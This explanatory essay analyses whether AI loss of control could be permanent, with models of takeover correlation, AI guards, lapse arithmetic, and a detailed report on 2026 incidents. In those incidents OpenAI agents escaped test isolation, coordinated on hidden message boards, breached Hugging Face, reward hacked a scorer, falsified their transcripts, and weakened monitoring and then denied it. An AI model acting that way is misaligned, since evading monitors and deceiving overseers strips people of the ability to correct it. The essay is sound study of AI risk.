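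With a short-term correlation advantage, the systems don't need a shared plan. Humanity loses if enough of them seek power within a short period, perhaps a few days, even if they are competing with one another. This would rarely happen by chance, but Carlsmith describes several possible causes. A war or natural disaster could make many takeover attempts more promising at once. Agent A's escape could also trigger other attempts if it becomes public. Agent B might join because it expects tighter controls once people have caught A, or because it hopes for a share of what A wins. So one lapse could start a disaster, but only if many other systems were already misaligned and had access to something worth taking. Carlsmith considers this kind of disaster harder to avoid than the coordinated kind because cutting the channels between the systems would not prevent it.

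A long-term correlation advantage exists if the same uncoordinated grabs for power would defeat humanity over a much longer period. In the example, people have six months to deal with A before B escapes. If they recover everything A took, humanity is back at full strength when B escapes. If A is still on its server farms, and then a third and a fourth agent escape, people may end up with little power even though no single escape was decisive. This advantage is easier to prevent than the short-term one because humanity would have to fail repeatedly to notice escapes, contain them and repair the damage.

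The claim that the loss of control would be permanent is strongest for the unilateral kind. For the other three kinds, the claim also requires additional misaligned systems and an explanation of why they would act at the right time.

### Other AI systems as guards

The usual proposal for preventing a unilateral advantage is to have AI systems watch one another. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, partly transcribed by a participant in Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro said that humans would probably be too slow to monitor AI systems, but that other AI systems could do it. He described a society of people and machines under a common constitution, in which each member would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke the rules. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses hope for a similar system, modelled on the checks and balances of the US constitution.

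*Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory* proposes dividing power among AI systems. Under this scheme, a takeover would require most of the systems to turn harmful, hide this from the others and stay coordinated for a long time. No individual system has to be perfectly aligned, as long as the systems' failures are not perfectly correlated.

Using several AI systems to guard against another may give much less protection if they share a flaw. Suppose three systems guard against a fourth, and each has a 10% chance of siding with it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three side with it is one in a thousand. But if half of each system's risk comes from a training flaw they all share, the chance is at least 5%, or fifty times as high. Amodei thinks shared flaws are likely, because AI companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a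 few base models. He adds that a small number of misaligned copies might do enormous damage with a technology that favours the attacker, even if most copies were on humanity's side.

Carlsmith worries that the AI systems used to hold other AI systems back would themselves be powerful. At some point, only a superhuman defender may be able to stop a superhuman hacker, and only an army that uses AI may be able to oppose another such army. People would then have kept system A from gaining a unilateral advantage by giving systems B, C and D enough power to hold it back. If all four joined forces, they might well win. They might be unable to join forces, since they might have no private way to communicate. But Carlsmith thinks it likely that, if development continues unabated, some set of AI systems will eventually have a coordination advantage.

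Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about what the guards would do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds in part to his claim that many equally powerful systems with different goals would not save humanity, because they might cooperate well enough to act as one. In a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he disputes the hope that each system would respect human rights for fear of upsetting a legal order that also protects it. He expects superintelligences to negotiate something close to a Pareto-efficient agreement, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If twenty of them had agreed to leave the Earth its sunlight but none cared about people, all twenty could gain by dividing the sunlight among themselves. They would also be intelligent enough to drop the clause about humans while keeping those that protect one another.

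This follows if no party to the bargain wants people to survive, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind. If even one of the twenty systems did, and had something to bargain with, an efficient agreement would probably leave the Earth alone, because sparing it would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The argument also requires that the systems can make agreements they trust, which is plausible for superintelligences but much less so for systems around human level. Trust is especially difficult while their relative power is changing, since a system that gains an advantage may have reason to break the deal.

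*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a more hopeful argument, that agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. Even if that is true of AI systems, it wouldn't necessarily protect people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* points out that the systems could have voluntary, well-balanced relations with one another while together acting as an unchecked government over humans.

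Carlsmith lists ways to reduce how much power the guards need, and so how much people depend on their goodwill. Some protection can come from AI tools that are not agents, such as a program that searches software for weaknesses and then stops. People can also use technology whose properties they can check themselves. Some kinds of defence may be easier than attack. Offline backups, for instance, are cheap to keep and hard to destroy from a distance.

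Developers can also make it harder for the guards to conspire by training them separately, giving them opposed jobs such as designer and inspector, and restricting communication between them. These measures have limits, because copies of one model can make the same choice without communicating, and companies put many of their models on the internet, where communication is hard to block. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems somewhat more capable than people, but would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

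### Conquests, a monopoly and coups

Nobody has data on AI takeovers, so both sides look to history. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) collects three cases in which a tiny force beat much larger opponents:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521.
- Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, although, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, an Inca army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby.
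- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from opponents who had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew little about the places they attacked, and they fought among themselves. He concludes that an AI system that used a moderate advantage well might not need godlike technology to take over.

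The usual objection is that disease accounts for much of the Spanish success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit as Spanish arms and strategy for the fall of the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo answers that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that disease helped the Spanish mainly by causing chaos they could exploit. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires. The second is reasonable, but it implies only that a small force with a moderate advantage may win if its opponents are already in disarray.

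Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures alongside their few successes. But at least one expedition failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived.

By the final assault on the Aztec capital, local allies made up roughly 99% of Cortés's army, with between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors alongside about 1,000 Spaniards. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. An AI takeover might similarly look like a war between human factions, in which one faction had AI advisers and discovered after winning that the advisers were in charge. An AI system would therefore not need to outmatch all of humanity at once, and people could stop it by refusing to take its side.

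The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, calls superintelligence a decisive advantage in the same sense as those weapons, and thinks whoever gets it first will be strongly tempted to use it before a rival catches up. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argued that many of the things that stop people from using such an advantage, such as reluctance to risk everything on even odds, need not apply to an AI system. One of Grace's readers doubted that the American advantage was decisive, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government might risk nuclear war to keep another country from gaining such a lead.

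Coups may be the closest comparison, because their success depends mainly on whether people cooperate. Carlsmith observes that no individual today could take over the world without other people's help, although some large groups acting together perhaps could. In September 1969, about 70 young officers seized power in Libya while the king was abroad, and hardly anyone resisted. In April 1961, French generals took control of Algiers, but their revolt collapsed within days after many of their conscripts heard President de Gaulle's radio appeal and refused to follow orders. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

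In a coup, each soldier or official tries to guess which side the others will join, and an AI agent might decide whether to follow another agent in a similar way. Refusal can spread as easily as obedience, which gives some protection against a coup. Armies and ministries run by copies of one model would lose much of this protection, since the copies would probably all obey or all refuse. Using several independently trained models and keeping people in some important posts would preserve more of it.

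## How does the risk add up over many lapses?

Few lapses would give an AI system anything like a decisive advantage. But companies run thousands of agents and lapses recur, so even a tiny chance that people never recover from a given lapse could add up. Nobody has measured that chance, so the numbers in the following model are invented and illustrate only what the total risk depends on.

### A simple model

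Suppose people recover from each lapse with probability r, and the outcome of each lapse is independent of the others. The chance that people recover from all n lapses is r^n, so the chance of at least one permanent loss of control is 1 − r^n. If r is 0.999 and there are 100 lapses a year, that chance is about 9.5% over one year and 63% over ten.

The result depends almost entirely on the expected number of unrecovered lapses, H = n(1 − r), which here is 0.1 a year. The chance of a permanent loss is very close to 1 − e^(−H). Including thousands of trivial lapses in the count raises n and lowers the average danger, but leaves H about the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this formula to a monthly risk of irreversible loss of control. For example, a risk of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

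The share of lapses that people fail to recover from probably won't stay constant. Four possible paths, all starting at 0.1% with 100 lapses a year, give very different totals:

| Unrecovered share of lapses | Chance of permanent loss within 5 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Falls to a half in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 20% | 25% | Certain |
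| Stays constant | 39% | 63% | Certain |
| Doubles every year, as systems become more capable | 96% | Almost certain | Certain |

In the first row, H adds up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. In the second row the danger also falls every year, but too slowly for the sum to stay finite. A permanent loss is therefore eventually certain, although its chance takes almost 600 years to reach one half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, for existential catastrophes of every kind, long-term survival is possible only if the total risk over all time is finite.

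How the risk adds up also depends on its source. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model. Step hazard depends on how much capability increases rather than how fast. A pause in development stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard keeps building because the agents already running continue to have lapses.

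Gan's main scenario starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of permanent loss of control. If the company first spends months on safety research alone, then follows the same path while still devoting all its spare computing power to safety, the risk in the model falls to 8%. The extra safety knowledge lowers the risk, since delay alone would only have added months of state hazard. Gan says nobody knows how quickly safety research produces such knowledge, and the 8% assumes a minimum rate.

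### Are lapses independent?

Real lapses would often share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's model is of a kind that turns one lapse in a hundred into a permanent loss of control, and a 90% chance that it never does. The average risk per lapse is still one in a thousand. But over 1,000 lapses, the chance of a permanent loss is about 10%, compared with 63% if the lapses were independent. A shared cause can therefore lower the total risk by concentrating it in a few unlucky cases.

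Lapses can also affect one another. An agent that gets loose for an afternoon might copy passwords or weaken a monitor, which would make the next lapse harder to recover from. But engineers usually fix whatever let the agent out. Which row of the table is closest to the truth depends largely on whether the damage or the repairs accumulate faster.

Even a long record of recoveries can leave a substantial risk of permanent loss. If people had recovered from all of 1,000 independent lapses, the true chance of not recovering from a lapse could still be as high as 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). At that rate, 100 lapses a year would mean a 26% chance of permanent loss every year. This limit applies only if later lapses resemble the earlier ones, which they would not if the argument about the treacherous turn is correct.

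### A state with no way out

A permanent loss of control is by definition what probability theory calls an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but not leave. If the world only moved between being in control of its AI systems and recovering from a lapse, a few bad years would hardly change the long-run average. But once permanent loss is possible, it eventually happens unless the risk of it falls quickly enough. At a constant rate of 0.1 unrecovered lapses a year, this takes about ten years on average.

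The classic example is the gambler's ruin, a problem that Blaise Pascal posed to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. A gambler who bets one coin at a time at even odds, against an opponent with unlimited money, will eventually go broke however many coins he starts with. He then has nothing left to bet, so he can't recover. If the odds favour him, starting with more coins makes ruin much less likely. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, he eventually goes broke with probability 67% if he starts with one coin, 13% if he starts with five and less than 2% if he starts with ten.

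This is a better model than the first one if lapses do damage that accumulates, such as stolen computing power or undiscovered copies of the AI. A run of lapses can then be fatal even if no single lapse is, as in Carlsmith's long-term correlation advantage. A society that usually repairs the damage faster than it occurs is like the gambler with favourable odds, and it gains a lot from reserves such as spare hardware and offline backups. If the damage usually occurs faster than society repairs it, reserves only postpone the ruin.

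### Many chances to catch a takeover

The same arithmetic can work against the AI system. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, such as copying the model's weights or renting servers under a false name, and each step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. If people can stop the attempt whenever they notice a step, it succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If better monitoring lowers each step's chance of going unnoticed to 90%, the attempt's chance of success falls to about 12%.

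People can also learn from an attempt that they catch. If they learned nothing, three attempts with a 36% chance of success each would give a 74% chance that at least one succeeded. If each failure led them to double their chance of noticing a step, from 5% to 10% and then to 20%, the chance would be only about 44%. Most of that would come from the first attempt, and attempts after the third would add almost nothing.

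These figures also assume independence, which is doubtful here too. An AI system that disables a monitor in its first step may be able to take the other nineteen unseen, and its overall chance of success could then be close to 95%. Even if the checks were independent, a five-step plan would succeed 77% of the time. Noticing a step also helps only if people understand what they have seen and can still act on it. Still, the calculation weakens the idea that a takeover needs only one mistake by the defenders, because a long plan may need many in a row.

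### Spread against response

The time it takes people to notice an escape matters more if the AI system is copying itself. If 100 copies double every two days, there will be about 280 after three days and 12,800 after fourteen. The doubling eventually stops because the copies run out of computers they can reach.

Suppose a response team can remove 1,000 copies a day. If it starts on day three, it can clear all of them within a day. On day fourteen the copies increase by about 5,300 a day, so the team falls further behind the longer it works. The dividing line is about 2,400 copies, which the population reaches on day nine. People who discovered the escape in the second week could work just as hard as people who discovered it in the first and still fail. (The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long detection takes in practice.)

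The outlook is better if the team's capacity grows with the problem, perhaps because it has software that searches many machines at once. The number of copies then falls as long as the team removes more than 29% of them each day. At 50% a day, it would bring 280 copies down to about one in 16 days, and 12,800 in 27. The eleven-day delay adds only about eleven days to the cleanup, although the copies could do a lot of harm in that time.

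Even a team that can easily remove copies faster than they spread may not find them all. If a search has a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, it has about a 25% chance of missing at least one of 280. With 12,800 copies, it would miss about 13 on average. Late detection, when there are more copies to find, therefore makes neutralisation much harder.

### What does irreversibility do to a decision?

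Waiting before giving an AI system more power can reduce the risk of an irreversible loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a similar choice about whether to develop land now or preserve it and decide later. Their reasoning also applies to a hypothetical example about AI.

Suppose a government can hand its power grid to an AI system this year or next year, and could never take it back. Doing it this year gains 10. From next year on, the arrangement will be worth either +100, with probability 60%, or −100, with probability 40%, which averages +20. Handing over the grid now is therefore worth 30 on average. If the government waits but learns nothing, it will face the same gamble next year, worth 20, so it should go ahead now.

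The answer changes if the government will know by next year how the arrangement would turn out. Waiting is then worth 60% of 100, or 60, because the government can hand over the grid only in the good case. Economists call the extra 40 the quasi-option value of waiting. A decision-maker who looks only at averages ignores this value and is therefore biased towards acting too early. Arrow and Fisher did not conclude that people should always avoid irreversible actions. If handing over the grid this year brought an additional gain of 50, acting now would be worth 70 and would be the right choice.

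*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) stresses that the option to wait has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) discusses the case where people can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. In that case, there is a stronger argument for at least some development. But Fisher and Hanemann thought that separate research could usually answer questions about environmental harm, such as whether a threatened plant has medical uses.

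People learn about AI both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology with both kinds of learning. With hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People can learn from running a system that cannot take over, much as they can from drilling a test well, but the lesson from the first run of one that could might come too late to use.

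Waiting also has drawbacks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that served people well could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people alive now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if all went well. Launching immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. When he allows for safety research, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years. The best delay is short if research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

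The 97% comes from adding up years of life among people who already exist. One critic pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. They would lose little from a delay of a few years but everything from extinction, so including them would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

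Delay can be risky even for someone who cares only about permanent catastrophes. If a society stops developing new technology while its existing technology still carries some constant risk, it stays in the third row of the table. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress may lower the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero for technology as a whole. The 2024 version includes an example in which faster progress in dangerous technology, with no matching progress in protection, makes catastrophe certain. These results are compatible with wanting to slow AI and speed up safety research.

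### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures may themselves be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It is better to refuse, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls. They apply the same reasoning to AI failures, which they define as events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If a failure is certain, and failures get worse as AI systems become more powerful, then safety measures that postpone the first one do more harm than good.

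Postponing a lapse can make things worse. In the bottom row of the table, a lapse in the fifth year is sixteen times as likely to be permanent as one in the first. A measure that only moved lapses from the first year to the fifth would do harm unless people used the time to get better at recovering.

Failure may not be certain, since people in the top row of the table have an 82% chance of never losing control for good. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability, and that near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, takes precision. A limit on reliability would rule out the top row, because the danger could not keep halving forever. But if the danger levelled off at one unrecovered lapse in 100,000, a permanent loss would take about 1,000 years on average, so its eventual certainty would be a poor reason to refuse protection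 now.

Another objection is that some measures also reduce the harm when control is lost. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could undo the damage from a very powerful system, but they grant that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could also grab them while falling. An independent way to cut an AI system's power is like a handle, whereas a patch that only hides small misbehaviour, so that a company feels safe deploying a stronger model, is more like chalk.

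They also consider whether minimising the size of the first failure is the right goal. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, stopping the first attack saves the village even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They agree that the village is worth saving, but suggest that AI may be different because a small early disaster could frighten people into preventing a larger one. This is the most persuasive part of their argument, since warning shots do sometimes change policy. But the argument does not require anyone to let the disaster happen if people can learn nearly as much from a lapse that is caught in time and reported.

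## What happened when oversight of AI agents lapsed in 2026?

Several lapses that came to light in 2026 give some idea of how long people take to notice a lapse and how hard it is to end. In the best-documented case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents.

### What METR expected

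METR had examined the possibility of such a lapse earlier in the year in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the agents that OpenAI and three other leading companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored its agents. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). It judged that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means for a highly robust one.

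The companies took part voluntarily. They could redact their private information, and any company could drop out silently before approving that information for publication. METR says that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. These conditions probably softened the report, which is a reason to doubt its reassuring findings more than its alarming ones.

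METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early December. It has reviewed parts of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a much larger amount of private data. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither review can show whether rogue deployments across the industry have become more robust since March.

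### How the agents found one another

The trouble at OpenAI started with training tasks that relied on files the agents could not get. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task with files it could not open because OpenAI had cut it off from the internet. It tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

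In late June, agents gained administrator rights to the package service while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Their heavy traffic knocked the service offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents had a new board within about a day. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and part of that training took place while the first board was in use. OpenAI later found that the training had reinforced a tendency to cheat by probing the computers around it. The first lapse therefore probably made the second more likely, because the model still had this tendency after engineers fixed the service.

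Isolation failed because the agents all relied on one shared service, which had never been designed to keep its users apart and had security flaws that nobody knew about. The agents also reached the internet from that service.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents did next: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. (METR's president, Chris Painter, put the number at about 10,000 at a Senate hearing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).) Roughly 1,200 agents found the new message board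 and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. They soon worked out conventions for addressing one another, sharing files and claiming jobs. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received a job that led back to that agent. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own test results so that the group would learn something. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with a good deal of pressure.

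On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July.

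Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main push joined in anyway. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents declined to take part, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Platformer notes that the investigators' search found only three to six agents that even briefly considered telling a person.

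### A scorer that never looked

The agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their solutions would be scored, since they did not need its data to find the answers. In an ExploitGym task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to derive the flag for any task without using the flaw. But some had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to fake a proper solution and erase the evidence that they had seen the flag.

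OpenAI's version of the test did no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

Many of the agents had been stuck from the start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some tasks were probably impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. Reward hacking is an old and mostly harmless problem, but these agents had a lot of time and computing power, and some ran for days.

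The agents falsified some of their own records, which is the most worrying finding for anyone hoping to catch a future lapse. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined (at least 96 of about 1,300) contain falsified entries, in which an agent appears to run one command while running another. All the cases they found were small and fairly obvious tests of the method. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. The agents that gave a reason for tampering said it was to trick the automated scorer, and none mentioned deceiving people. But people read the same transcripts, so a method that works on a scorer could also hide a rogue deployment from its overseers.

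### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, and they concentrated on its last week. Their work did not cover the message boards in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They could not run the research model that did most of the hacking, and OpenAI could redact private information from their report. METR took no payment, although Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

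They needed that access because no human team could have read so much text in the time available. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them.

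The scale of the attack seems well established, since Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's own investigation both support it. The agents' motives are less certain. Almost everything known about the events after 13 July, which matter most for judging the recovery, comes from OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, point out that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. As far as they know, everyone who examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent.

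### Who noticed, and when?

People saw signs of trouble several times before OpenAI understood what was happening.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the first message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
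| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator's rights over the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted tests two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | It locked the remaining agents out, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
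| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | It alerted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the attack, and testing continued or soon resumed each time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Presumably each sign looked like an ordinary fault to the people who saw it, such as an agent misusing a package service. Only someone who put the sightings together would have seen that a group of agents kept finding ways out.

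OpenAI already had monitoring that might have done this. It used AI monitors to read agents' reasoning in many other settings, but had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight. They also depend on agents reasoning in a form that a monitor can follow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that people could not fully understand.

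OpenAI has since required such monitoring for all tests and task-based training in which its strongest models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if anyone had rated the alert as severe.

### How much of the recovery was luck?

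At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including every agent that Wijk and colleagues identified as a main coordinator of the attack. The transcripts contain no sign that the agents expected to run out of budget then. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the agents, but do not know what the process was or whether anyone intended this. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

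Hugging Face still deserves credit for revoking the stolen credentials and asking Modal, a cloud company, to close off a customer's application that the agents were using as a base. But it was facing far fewer agents than the 700 that had broken in, and nobody can say how it would have done against all of them.

The agents that remained then turned back towards OpenAI's own network. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, agents gained administrator's control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and their activity inside OpenAI set off the alarm. If they had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack. (It might still have found out, because Hugging Face's investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.)

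Cleaning up took longer than stopping the attack. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They also had to rebuild the cluster. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more version in light use. All this happened inside a single company that owned the machines and had full authority over them.

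On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service without breaking in again. Shutting down agents therefore gives only partial protection until someone also removes what they left behind.

Even so, OpenAI never lost the ability to correct its mistake. The agents ran on computing power it supplied, and their numbers grew because it launched new batches. Its summary of the incident describes no agent copying the model's weights to an outside computer. When OpenAI decided to shut the agents down, nothing stopped it. This fits METR's judgement from the spring fairly well, except that 1,200 agents is a lot for a "small" rogue deployment. Whether this was a rogue deployment is debatable, because OpenAI had started the agents on purpose and only their joint project was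 unauthorised.

People regained control mainly through ordinary administration, once they understood that they had lost it. Before then, luck mattered more. Apparently nobody intended the mass stop on 12 July to end the attack. The agents also drew attention by crashing a service and setting off alarms. Above all, they were trying to pass a test, not outlast it. When their access to Hugging Face ended, one assumed that the service was down for maintenance and decided to wait. Hobbhahn called the year's incidents warning shots and told the senators that "Next time, we may not be so lucky."

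### Other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the news came out in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier. On 26 May, the agents began editing from an account whose name matched an administrator's except for one lookalike Cyrillic letter. Moody also describes a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

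In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic made a disclosure about three of its models. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that Meta made a similar admission. The problem therefore extends beyond one company's model or one badly configured service, although these companies all train agents in broadly similar ways.

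In October, after beginning to tighten its safeguards, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These incidents did less damage than the July attack, but they may matter more for whether people can regain control, because an agent that weakens a monitor makes the next lapse harder to notice, largely regardless of its motive.

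Nobody knows how many other lapses there were. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many incidents may never become public. The long delays over the wiki and the Medicare portal suggest his worry is reasonable. Known incidents are mostly lapses that people noticed and ended, so a list of them will tend to make recovery look easier than it is.

### Was this halfway to a takeover?

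Cotra, one of the three investigators, published a personal view in the same week as the report. She wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was measuring the distance from the reward hacks known six months earlier, not estimating how likely a takeover is. A typical case then was a single agent editing a test so that its own code would pass. The July agents were far more numerous and cooperative, and they tampered with records and carried on projects that outlived individual agents.

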